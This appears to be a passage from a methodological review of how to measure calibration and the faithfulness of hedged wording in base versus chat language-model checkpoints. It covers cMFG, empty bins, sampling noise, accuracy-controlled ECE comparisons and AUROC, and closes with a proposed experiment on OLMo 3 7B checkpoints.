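| Random between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 at low confidence, 1.0 at high confidence | 0.750 | 0.625 | +0.125 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1 minus confidence | 0.500 | 0.667 | −0.167 | −1 | −1 |
| Equal to confidence | 1.000 | 0.667 | +0.333 | 1 | 1 |

The second and fourth strategies have the same cMFG, but a reader can learn about the model's confidence only from the fourth. Perfect faithfulness gives a difference of only 0.333, so a value such as 0.125 is more than a third of the difference for perfect faithfulness.

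An ordinary shuffle brings back some of the problem that cMFG was meant to solve. Suppose a chat checkpoint follows the fourth strategy and has high confidence on 90% of questions. Most of the shuffled decisiveness scores are then 1.0, so the shuffled score is 0.525 and the difference is 0.225. The same strategy had a difference of 0.125 when confidence was spread evenly. To prevent this, the researcher can draw each replacement score from an answer in a randomly chosen bin. The shuffled score is then 0.625 in both cases.

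Slope and rank correlation should accompany the difference because each can mislead alone. If a checkpoint's decisiveness rises steadily from 0.90 to 0.95 as its confidence rises from 0 to 1, the rank correlation is perfect, but the slope is only 0.05 and few readers would notice the change in wording. If nearly all answers are plain statements, the rank correlation depends on the few hedged ones, so the report should also give the number of hedged answers. Both measures should use individual questions from one dataset at a time. Otherwise, if a checkpoint hedges more on a hard dataset than on an easy one, its hedging could appear to track its confidence even if it hedges at random within each dataset.

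### Empty bins

cMFG assumes that every bin contains answers, but a chat checkpoint may have almost none with low confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always between 0.6 and 1 and which is perfectly faithful there. If the researcher fills the empty bins with 0.5, its score is well below 1. With four filled bins and six empty ones, it is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.70. Leaving the empty bins out would give 1.00, and counting them as zero would give 0.40.

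The same paper proposes a revised measure, cMFG*, which covers only the range between the checkpoint's lowest and highest observed confidence and weights each bin by its width. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning and reports the mean, cMFG and cMFG* for each of three estimates of internal confidence.

cMFG* solves the problem of empty bins for one model but can bias a comparison of two, because each is averaged over its own range. If a base checkpoint's confidence runs from 0.2 to 1 and a chat checkpoint's from 0.6 to 1, and both always answer plainly, their scores are 0.60 and 0.80. The difference again comes entirely from confidence. Nor does the revision help with constant hedging, since a checkpoint that covers the full range and always has a decisiveness of 0.5 still scores 0.75.

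When comparing base and chat checkpoints, it is better to use only the bins that are well filled in both. In the earlier example with five bins, a minimum of 30 answers per bin leaves the top three, which cover confidence from 0.4 to 1. This keeps 75% of the base checkpoint's answers and 97% of the chat checkpoint's. The report should state both shares, because the comparison excludes the least confident answers, where a missing hedge does the most harm.

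Restricting the range also changes the baselines. Over a range of width w, the best constant decisiveness is the midpoint, which scores 1 − w/4. For confidence from 0.4 to 1, that is 0.85, and always answering plainly scores 0.70. A model could therefore score a cMFG of 0.80 on these bins even if its decisiveness didn't track its confidence at all. The shuffled baseline accounts for this if the researcher calculates it on the same bins.

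The treatment of values on bin edges also affects the score slightly. With 20 samples, confidence can take only multiples of 0.05 from 0 to 1. If edge values go into the lower bin, as Eikema and colleagues specify, and the values within each bin are equally common, always answering plainly scores about 0.52. Putting edge values in the upper bin instead gives about 0.48. The untuned chat models' scores of 0.52–0.53 are therefore almost exactly what plain statements alone would produce.

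### The scores of two base checkpoints

*MetaFaith* appears to be the only published study that applies cMFG to pretrained base checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tested two of them and their chat versions, as well as three stages of Tülu 3 8B. None of the main prompts contained demonstrations. One prompt did not mention uncertainty, and four others asked for it, each in different words. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

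| Checkpoint | No request for hedges | Best prompt for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B chat | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that base checkpoints are less faithful than their chat versions and that Tülu 3 improves from stage to stage. The first conclusion fits both pairs, but the second holds only for the best prompts, which the researchers picked for each dataset after seeing the scores. When prompts don't include a request for hedges, Tülu 3 does not improve after SFT, and all three of its stages score lower than the Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint they came from.

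Differences in the range of confidence could explain the base checkpoints' lower scores. On PopQA without a request for hedges, the Qwen base checkpoint scored 0.29 and its chat version 0.52. A checkpoint that always answers plainly would score about 0.50 if its confidence covered the whole range, but about 0.30 if its confidence never rose above 0.6 and the calculation left out the empty bins. The gap between the two Qwen checkpoints could therefore arise even if they worded their answers the same way.

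Other results in the study also point to a problem with empty bins. With ten filled bins, the score cannot fall much below 0.25 whatever the model writes, yet GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on one dataset, and the final Tülu 3 8B scored 0.14 on another. The same objection applies to the study's finding that methods for improving calibration damage faithfulness. One of those methods produced scores of 0.10 to 0.17 in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that it changed the spread of the confidence estimates rather than the wording.

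The Llama base checkpoint looks less faithful than its chat version by cMFG, but more faithful by the rank correlation between average confidence and average decisiveness, which was 0.65 for the base checkpoint and −0.09 for the chat version. For the Qwen pair, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. Because these correlations compare averages across datasets, they show whether a checkpoint hedges more on datasets where it is less sure, but not whether it hedges on the right questions. Since the two measures disagree for Llama, the study leaves the direction of the effect open.

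Estimating confidence is also difficult because the researchers obtained the 20 comparison responses by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, and gave each response equal weight. Beam search normally returns distinct strings, so an answer with a probability of 0.95 can appear once among 20 beams, next to 19 unlikely alternatives. A checkpoint that writes full sentences may fill several beams with paraphrases of one answer and look more confident than a checkpoint that gives only a name. Independent samples avoid this bias but add random error.

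### Noise from a small number of samples

When a model's true internal confidence is 0.5, an estimate from 20 samples is off by 0.09 on average. Faithfulness depends only on the size of the gap, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel. An answer whose decisiveness exactly matches its true confidence of 0.5 therefore scores 0.91 on average instead of 1. At a true confidence of 0.95, such an answer scores 0.96 on average. Sampling noise thus lowers the score of a base checkpoint with middling confidence more than that of a chat checkpoint whose confidence is nearly always close to 1.

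Averaging by bin reduces this difference, but some answers land in the wrong bin. If a chat checkpoint has a true confidence of 0.9 on 800 questions, the estimate will be 0.8 or lower on about 106 of them. These misplaced answers may well outnumber the ones that belong in the lower bins. Most of the misplaced answers rightly sound confident, but the score counts them as missing a hedge.

Noise also flattens the regression slope, especially when confidence covers a narrow range. For perfectly faithful answers with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected slope is about 0.91 with 20 samples. If confidence instead has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected slope drops to about 0.71, which a researcher could easily mistake for a loss of faithfulness after post-training.

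Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy, and 100 samples bring the standard error at 0.5 down from 0.11 to 0.05. A cheaper one is to draw two separate batches for each question. The researcher can use the first batch to assign answers to bins and the second to calculate the gap, so that the error that put an answer in the wrong bin does not also enter its score. The two batches also give a corrected slope:

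slope = cov(decisiveness, batch 1) / cov(batch 1, batch 2)

Here cov is the covariance across questions. The errors in the two batches are independent, so on average they do not contribute to the denominator. A regression on one batch divides by a variance that includes them. If the difference between the checkpoints shrinks as the number of samples grows, noise caused part of it.

### Unanswered questions

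Responses that give no answer have no faithfulness score. Liu and colleagues excluded them and reported that they made up at most 5% of responses in any setting. Excluding them is reasonable as long as the report gives the number excluded from each arm.

Leaving out the empty bins can matter a great deal when one checkpoint declines to answer more often than the other. For example, a chat checkpoint that says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 0.4, and otherwise makes plain statements, would have a cMFG of 0.70. A base checkpoint that answers everything plainly would score 0.50, even though both word their answers with equal certainty.

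A chat checkpoint that declines to answer when it has low confidence is expressing uncertainty without hedging, and faithfulness scores cannot measure this. The researcher can group the questions by the base checkpoint's confidence and count how often the chat checkpoint declined in each group. If the base checkpoint also had low confidence on most of the declined questions, declining has probably replaced hedging. It also helps to repeat the faithfulness comparison on only the questions that both checkpoints answered, and to state how many there were.

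## Allowing for changes in accuracy and in the answers given

A calibration score can change when accuracy changes but confidence does not. This matters when comparing base and chat checkpoints because post-training often changes accuracy by a few points. In the MMLU experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 62.8% of questions correctly as a base checkpoint in plain text and 69.1% as a chat checkpoint in its template.

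### Identical confidence at two levels of accuracy

Suppose two checkpoints with these accuracies both had a confidence of 0.9 in every answer they chose. All the answers would fall into one bin, so the ECE would be the gap between 0.9 and the accuracy:

- base: |0.628 − 0.9| = 0.272
- chat: |0.691 − 0.9| = 0.209

The chat checkpoint looks better calibrated, although its confidence is the same as the base checkpoint's on every question. The Brier score also changes with accuracy even when confidence stays the same. For a constant confidence q and an accuracy a, it equals q² + a(1 − 2q), which gives 0.308 for the base checkpoint and 0.257 for the chat checkpoint.

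If confidence stays the same, higher accuracy brings an overconfident model closer to calibration but takes an underconfident one further away. For example, if both checkpoints had a confidence of 0.5 in every answer, their ECEs would be 0.128 and 0.191, and the more accurate checkpoint would have the higher ECE.

Confidence doesn't have to be constant for this to happen. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider two models with the same spread of confidence in their right answers (average μ₁) and the same spread in their wrong ones (average μ₀). If both models are overconfident in every bin, then

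ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

If average confidence stays at 0.95 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones, ECE falls from 0.266 to 0.213 as accuracy rises from 62.8% to 69.1%.

Researchers knew of this link before they studied it in language models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found an almost linear relationship between ECE and error rate in image classifiers after rescaling each model's confidence. It then judged each model by how far its calibration score was from the score expected at its accuracy. That approach needs many models, because a single base and chat pair gives no trend to measure against.

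Post-training is usually found to worsen calibration, and the dependence of ECE on accuracy often makes this effect look smaller. Chat checkpoints tend to be overconfident and slightly more accurate than base checkpoints, and the extra accuracy lowers their ECE. If their ECE is still higher than the base checkpoint's, the gain in accuracy can't be the reason. A lower ECE for the chat checkpoint needs more checking, because the gain in accuracy could explain it.

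### When different questions become easy

The faithfulness formula does not take into account whether answers are correct, so a gain in accuracy cannot directly change the score. But post-training can change which questions are easy for a model, which can change the score even if the model words every answer as before.

Suppose both checkpoints answer geography questions without hedging, with a decisiveness of 1.0, and put "possibly" in front of every medical answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5. At an internal confidence of 0.9, a geography answer has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a medical answer 0.6. If 80% of the base checkpoint's answers at that level are about geography, their average faithfulness is 0.84. If post-training makes many medical questions easy, so that the chat checkpoint's answers at that level are split evenly between the two topics, the average falls to 0.75.

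cMFG does not prevent this, because different questions may occupy a given level of confidence in the two checkpoints. Calculating the score separately for each topic would reveal the cause here, as would comparing the two checkpoints' wording question by question.

### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose a framework called ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), which compares the calibration of two models in three ways:

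- **Same-outcome questions.** Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models then have equal accuracy on the questions that remain.
- **Reweighting.** Keep every question, but change the weights of one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's.
- **A shared pool of answers.** Collect both models' answers to each question and have each model rate its confidence in all of them. Both models then rate the same set of true and false answers.

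To bring the chat checkpoint's accuracy of 69.1% down to 62.8%, the weights are

- right answers: 0.628 / 0.691 ≈ 0.91
- wrong answers: (1 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.691) = 0.372 / 0.309 ≈ 1.20

With 1,000 questions, the 691 right answers then count as 628 and the 309 wrong ones as 372. If every answer has a confidence of 0.9, the chat checkpoint's ECE rises from 0.209 to 0.272, the same as the base checkpoint's. The adjustment reduces precision only slightly here, since the weighted sample is about as precise as 982 unweighted answers.

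Yang and colleagues applied the framework to eight pairs of models or settings on five datasets. They used three estimates of confidence (a stated number, the probability of "true" and agreement among samples) and both ECE and the Brier score. With three ways of controlling for accuracy, this produced 720 comparisons. In 265 of them, or 37%, the model or setting with the better raw score had the worse score after controlling for accuracy. Of these reversals, 122 persisted in at least 95% of resamples of the questions.

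The study compared smaller models with larger ones, and thinking modes with non-thinking modes or high reasoning effort with low, but it did not compare base checkpoints with chat checkpoints. Reversals were much less common when the two accuracies differed by no more than 10 percentage points. The accuracies were that close in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, so base and chat comparisons may reverse less often, but this needs testing.

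The three methods can also give conflicting results. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence on TriviaQA for two sizes of Qwen2.5, which have accuracies of 41.4% and 71.7%.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| Same-outcome questions | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| Reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 32.8% | 40.0% |
| Shared pool of answers | 28.4% | 18.6% |

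The larger model is clearly better calibrated before the adjustment and with a shared pool. It is clearly worse calibrated after reweighting, and the two models are about equal on same-outcome questions.

### What reweighting assumes

Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default because it uses the full sample. Reweighting assumes what they call conditional exchangeability, which here means that if the model had been less accurate, the distribution of its confidence in right answers would have been the same, and so would the distribution of its confidence in wrong answers.

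A well-calibrated model would become less confident as the questions became harder for it. Suppose a chat checkpoint has a confidence of 0.9 in half of its answers and 0.5 in the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. Its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is 0. Suppose the base checkpoint is also perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.8 in half of its answers and 0.4 in the other half, so its accuracy is 60%.

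Both checkpoints start with no calibration error. Reweighting the chat checkpoint to 60% accuracy gives it an average confidence of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.08, so it looks worse than the base checkpoint. Reweighting the base checkpoint up to 70% accuracy instead gives the base checkpoint an ECE of 0.08, so the chat checkpoint looks better.

Some of the published reversals may therefore come from the adjustment, especially where the accuracies were far apart. A researcher who reweights should do it in both directions. If the ranking depends on which checkpoint is reweighted, we can't tell from the adjustment which one is better calibrated.

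### Stated confidence in three pairs of checkpoints

Proskurina and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

For each question, the researchers calculated the probability of every option and took the most probable one as the model's answer. They then showed the model the question with that answer and asked for the probability that it was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. This prevented the model from switching to another answer when stating its confidence.

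The table gives the value for the base checkpoint, then the value for the chat checkpoint, in percent.

| Pair and benchmark | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 22.8 | 6.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 59.1 → 47.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 |
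| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 10.8 → 11.9 | 8.4 → 10.2 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
| Llama, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

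Stated confidence rose in all nine rows, and its calibration improved in six. The calibration of the answer probabilities got worse in all nine.

In the Llama result on ARC-Easy, which looks like the greatest success, ECE fell from 33.0 in the base checkpoint to 8.5 in the chat checkpoint. Accuracy is 82.2% in both, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the fall. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that ECE does not reflect the direction of an error. The base checkpoint's average stated confidence is 33.0 points below its accuracy, which matches its ECE, so all of its error is underconfidence. The chat checkpoint's average is 8.2 points above its accuracy, which accounts for nearly all of its ECE. A checkpoint with the same accuracy that stated 90.4% for every question, regardless of content, would have an ECE of 8.2.

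The other Llama rows support this reading. Across all three benchmarks, the base checkpoint's average stated confidence stays between 46.8% and 49.2%, and the chat checkpoint's between 90.4% and 91.8%, although the questions differ considerably in difficulty. If we assume the base checkpoint always states 48.1% and the chat checkpoint always states 91.1%, the constant-confidence formula predicts all six Llama values for the ECE of stated confidence to within 1.3 points.

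By this measure, the chat checkpoint is better calibrated when accuracy is closer to 91% than to 48%, as on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, and worse calibrated on MMLU, where accuracy is lower. The improvement on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA may therefore be only a shift in average confidence. The chat checkpoint's confidence may still vary usefully from question to question, but ECE provides little evidence that it does.

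### Scoring one answer or all four

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about stated confidence. When they asked for a percentage, ECE averaged 0.393 for base checkpoints, and for chat checkpoints it averaged 0.549 with plain-text prompts and 0.608 with their chat templates.

Much of the conflict comes from which answers the studies scored. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was right 57 to 85% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, so a quarter of the answers were right regardless of the model's accuracy.

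The same rise in confidence can improve one score and worsen the other. Suppose a base checkpoint gives a confidence of 49.2% for every answer it rates and a chat checkpoint gives 90.4%, which are the Llama averages on ARC-Easy.

| Answers scored | Share that are right | ECE at 49.2% | ECE at 90.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer only | 82.2% | 33.0% | 8.2% |
| All four options | 25% | 24.2% | 65.4% |

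For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, both studies found higher ECE in the chat version than in the base version. It rose from 16.6% to 23.7% in one study and from 34.8% to 51.3% (with the template) in the other. The prompts also differed. In the template, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option as the chat checkpoint's own reply, which they found raises its confidence.

Scoring all four options works like the shared pool in ACE, since both checkpoints rate the same answers and the share of those answers that are correct does not depend on either checkpoint's accuracy. It tests whether a checkpoint gives low confidence to false answers, including ones it would never give. Users normally see only the chosen answer, so scoring just that answer suits a study of hedging better. Researchers should state which method they used and report average confidence and accuracy alongside ECE, so that readers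 can tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

### Questions on which both checkpoints give the same answer

A more direct way to allow for changed answers is to keep only the questions on which both checkpoints give the same answer. This excludes questions that both get wrong with different answers, whereas ACE's same-outcome questions include them.

Proskurina and colleagues applied this check to the models' explanations of their answers, not to their confidence. They sampled five explanations for each question and measured how much the five differed. On CommonsenseQA, they repeated the comparison using only explanations that supported an answer both checkpoints had chosen, and cut each pair of explanations to the same length. This left 904 to 1,104 of the 1,200 questions, depending on the model.

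| Pair | Change in variety, all questions | Change in variety, matched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.080 | −0.036 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.088 | −0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.041 | −0.012 |

As the study concluded, the explanations became more alike after instruction tuning in every case. But matching answers and lengths removed more than half of the effect for Qwen and about 70% of it for Llama. Because the researchers matched both together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

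The same restriction is useful for hedges. Suppose two checkpoints answer 1,000 questions with the following made-up hedging rates.

| Questions | Number | Base answers with a hedge | Chat answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from both | 700 | 10% | 14% |
| Different answers | 300 | 50% | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 22% | 17.3% |

The chat checkpoint hedges more often than the base checkpoint when both give the same answer, but less often overall, because it hedges less on the 300 questions where their answers differ. Fewer hedges may be appropriate on those questions if most of the new answers are right. If most are wrong, post-training has replaced doubtful answers with confident errors. The researcher should therefore also report the accuracy of both checkpoints on those questions.

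Even when the answers match, internal confidence may not, so the matched comparison still needs an estimate of confidence for each checkpoint.

### The objection to selecting on a result of training

Comparing only the questions on which the two checkpoints agree can bias the comparison, because post-training affects the chat checkpoint's answers and therefore which questions are included. These questions are usually easier than the rest, so the restriction removes many of the cases where the base checkpoint was unsure. Post-training may have changed hedging most in those cases.

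Selecting only the questions that both checkpoints get right or both get wrong can also distort calibration. Suppose the chat checkpoint has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and the base checkpoint 0.6, and both are perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, both are right on 48% of questions and both are wrong on 8%. Accuracy on the selected questions is therefore 48/56, or 86%. The chat checkpoint has an ECE of 0.06 on these questions and the base checkpoint 0.26, although both have an ECE of 0 on the full set.

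The usual reply is that matched and unmatched comparisons measure different things. A matched comparison tests whether post-training changed the wording of answers the model would have given anyway. An unmatched one measures how hedging changed over the whole set, including through changes in the answers. These are close to the direct and total effects distinguished earlier.

The reply is stronger here than in a medical trial, where each patient normally receives only one treatment and nobody knows how that patient would have done on the other. A researcher can run both checkpoints on every question, find all the questions where the answer stayed the same, and compare the wording on those. Comparing the base checkpoint's right answers with the chat checkpoint's right answers mixes different questions, because the two checkpoints get different sets of questions right.

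This defence applies to hedging rates and average confidence in the matched group, but not to ECE. As the example with independent errors shows, a model that is calibrated on a full set of questions may not be calibrated on a subset selected by outcome. For questions that both checkpoints got wrong, comparing their confidence is more informative than comparing their ECE. The report should also state how many questions the matched group contains and how its hedging rates differ from those on the remaining questions. If answers are sampled, chance affects which questions match, so the researcher should repeat the matching on fresh samples.

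### Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The most common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every confidence does not change AUROC, so researchers can use it to test whether a gain in calibration is more than a shift in average confidence.

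*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the difference between ECE and AUROC with two imaginary models. One states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is only 0.5. The other states 95% when right and 60% when wrong, and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.16, but its AUROC is 1.

Cacioli also tested a real pair, Llama 3 8B base and instruct, on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, using average token log-probability as the estimate of confidence. Accuracy rose from 47.8% in the base checkpoint to 58.4% in the chat checkpoint, while AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.833, so post-training evidently changed accuracy much more than discrimination. A second measure, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, was higher for the base checkpoint on TriviaQA (30.0% against 26.3%) but higher for the chat checkpoint on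 Natural Questions (15.7% against 14.5%).

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The original scoring program often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence. A check against human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The correction raised accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points and changed the ranking of the study's four models. The same fault could easily affect a comparison of base and chat versions, where one checkpoint answers with a name and the other with a sentence. Any adjustment for accuracy would then correct for a difference that the scoring program had created, so people should check a sample of the correctness labels for each checkpoint.

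AUROC also depends partly on accuracy. Suppose a base checkpoint gives 60 right answers with a confidence of 0.9, 30 wrong ones with a confidence of 0.4, and 10 wrong ones with a confidence of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.875. If post-training corrects the 30 doubtful answers and raises their confidence to 0.9, only the 10 confident errors remain, and AUROC falls to 0.5. The chat checkpoint is much more accurate, but its AUROC is lower because the remaining errors are those that already had the same confidence as right answers in the base checkpoint.

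Psychologists have a measure, meta-d′/d′, that is intended to allow for task performance. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes how signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones) from a general tendency to be confident. d′ measures how well an observer tells two alternatives apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings. The ratio is 1 if confidence reflects all the information behind the choice and below 1 if some of it is lost.

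*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ wherever possible, but acknowledges that recent work has challenged the ratio's independence from task performance. Cacioli argues that the measure does not suit open-ended questions, because it requires a choice between two alternatives. In an earlier paper, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), he had applied the ratio to such questions, using one model stored at two levels of numerical precision. The two versions gave the same ranking of four subject areas by AUROC but unrelated rankings by the ratio, so AUROC is the safer choice for free-text answers.

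AUROC also works for hedges if decisiveness takes the place of confidence. When every answer is either hedged or plain, with a single score for each, it has a simple form:

AUROC = 0.5 + (hedging rate on wrong answers − hedging rate on right answers) / 2

In the earlier example of total and direct effects, the base checkpoint hedged 50% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.725. The chat checkpoint hedged 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.75. Its hedges separated wrong answers from right ones slightly better, even though it hedged less often overall.

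## A complete design, its analysis, and how to judge a published comparison

A small group could combine the controls from the earlier sections in one experiment on OLMo 3 7B. Each of its four public checkpoints (base, SFT, DPO and final) needs about 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. The main question is whether hedges follow internal confidence more closely in the final checkpoint or in the base checkpoint.

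### Questions, prompts and arms

The questions come from PopQA. The group first removes those with more than one correct answer, because a hedge there may express doubt about the question. Yona and colleagues did this by keeping certain types of question that had a single listed answer, but acknowledged that the method may be imperfect. The group also removes questions whose answers change over time, then draws 1,600 from the rest, 400 from each of four levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The sample then includes easy and hard questions without using either checkpoint's answers to select them.

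The group then writes 32 prompts, each with its own instruction and four demonstrations from TriviaQA. It assigns 50 of the questions to each prompt and uses the same prompt for a given question in every arm. Each prompt has five versions, with hedges in 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the demonstration answers.

In each arm, the model answers every question 41 times at a temperature of 1. A judge model scores the wording of the first answer. The next 20 answers determine its confidence bin, and the last 20 provide the internal confidence for the faithfulness score. One arm therefore requires 1,600 × 41 = 65,600 generations.

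| Part of the experiment | Arms | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Base and final checkpoints, each in plain text and in the chat template, with five hedged shares | 20 | 1,312,000 |
| SFT and DPO checkpoints in plain text, with five hedged shares | 10 | 656,000 |
| Final checkpoint in the template without demonstrations | 1 | 65,600 |
| Second run of the base checkpoint in plain text, with half of the demonstrations hedged | 1 | 65,600 |
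| Pilot with the base and final checkpoints, using 100 other questions under each of 8 prompts | 2 | 65,600 |
| Total | | 2,164,800 |

At an assumed 20 short answers a second, this would take about 30 hours on one graphics card. Using one batch of 20 samples instead of two would save about 1.06 million generations but bring back the sampling noise described earlier. Dropping one hedged share would save 393,600 generations. Adding prompts doesn't increase the number of generations, because each question is still run with only one prompt. If every question were run with all 32 prompts, the 31 main arms would need about 65 million generations.

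Judging can take more computation than generating. Yona and colleagues' method calls the judge once for the scored answer and twice for each sample, first to extract the sample's claim and then to check whether it contradicts the scored answer. With 40 samples, that is 81 calls per question and about 4.1 million in total, excluding the pilot. For short factual answers, the group can instead remove the hedges, standardize the spelling of names, and ask the judge about each distinct pair of answers only once.

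Scoring decisiveness takes 51,200 calls. Two more judges should score the 16,000 plain-text answers from the base and final checkpoints, because the choice of judge can matter more than the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses a safety benchmark in which the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The group should check whether the judges disagree about the difference between the checkpoints, since a judge that is equally strict with both does little harm to the comparison.

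Two people label 200 answers from each of the seven combinations of checkpoint and format, for a total of 2,800 labels. For a second estimate of confidence, the group records the probability the checkpoint assigns to "true" for each scored answer. This requires another 51,200 runs of the model, but the model doesn't generate any text.

### What to fix in advance

The group should choose one primary outcome before collecting the main data. In this design, that outcome is the tracking score, which is cMFG minus its shuffled baseline, calculated on the confidence bins that contain at least 30 answers from both checkpoints. The main result is the final checkpoint's tracking score minus the base checkpoint's, in plain text and averaged over the five hedged shares. The hedging rate, accuracy, internal confidence, the effect of the template and the results for SFT and DPO are secondary outcomes.

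The group should also publish its question list, prompts, stopping rule, treatment of non-answers, judge prompt and analysis code in advance, so that it can't choose among many reasonable settings after seeing the results. Messing cites a re-evaluation of research that used language models to label data, in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

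A published plan also helps readers interpret later changes to a study. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) first trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, as planned, using only questions on which its most common answer was correct. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which meant stopping under the decision rule in his plan. He then trained the model on all the questions, and AUROC reached 0.774. He reported both results and labelled the second as exploratory, so readers know he chose the successful method after the first failed.

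### Pairing the answers by question

Both checkpoints answer the same questions, so the analysis should start from the difference on each question. A question that is hard for one checkpoint is often hard for the other, and taking the difference removes much of this shared variation. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error (SE) of a paired difference is

SE² = SE(base)² + SE(chat)² − 2 × correlation × SE(base) × SE(chat)

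As an invented example, suppose faithfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions in each checkpoint, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the paired differences is then √(0.09 + 0.09 − 0.09) = 0.3. Without pairing, it would be 0.42.

To detect a difference of 0.03 with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the number of questions must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.03² = 784

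The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An unpaired comparison would need 1,568 questions for each checkpoint. A difference of 0.03 is fairly small, since Liu and colleagues found that asking for uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2.

Miller also gives an example with a difference of 0.03 and calculates that it requires 969 questions. He takes the variance of the paired differences to be 1/9, but his assumed correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, so the correct number is about 727.

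Scoring more than one answer to each question can reduce the number of questions needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the noise from sampling answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.09 variance comes from sampling answers and 0.03 from lasting differences between questions. With five independent answers per question, the variance falls to 0.03 + 0.06/5 = 0.042, and 366 questions are enough. The five hedged shares provide five scored answers per question, though each comes from a slightly different prompt.

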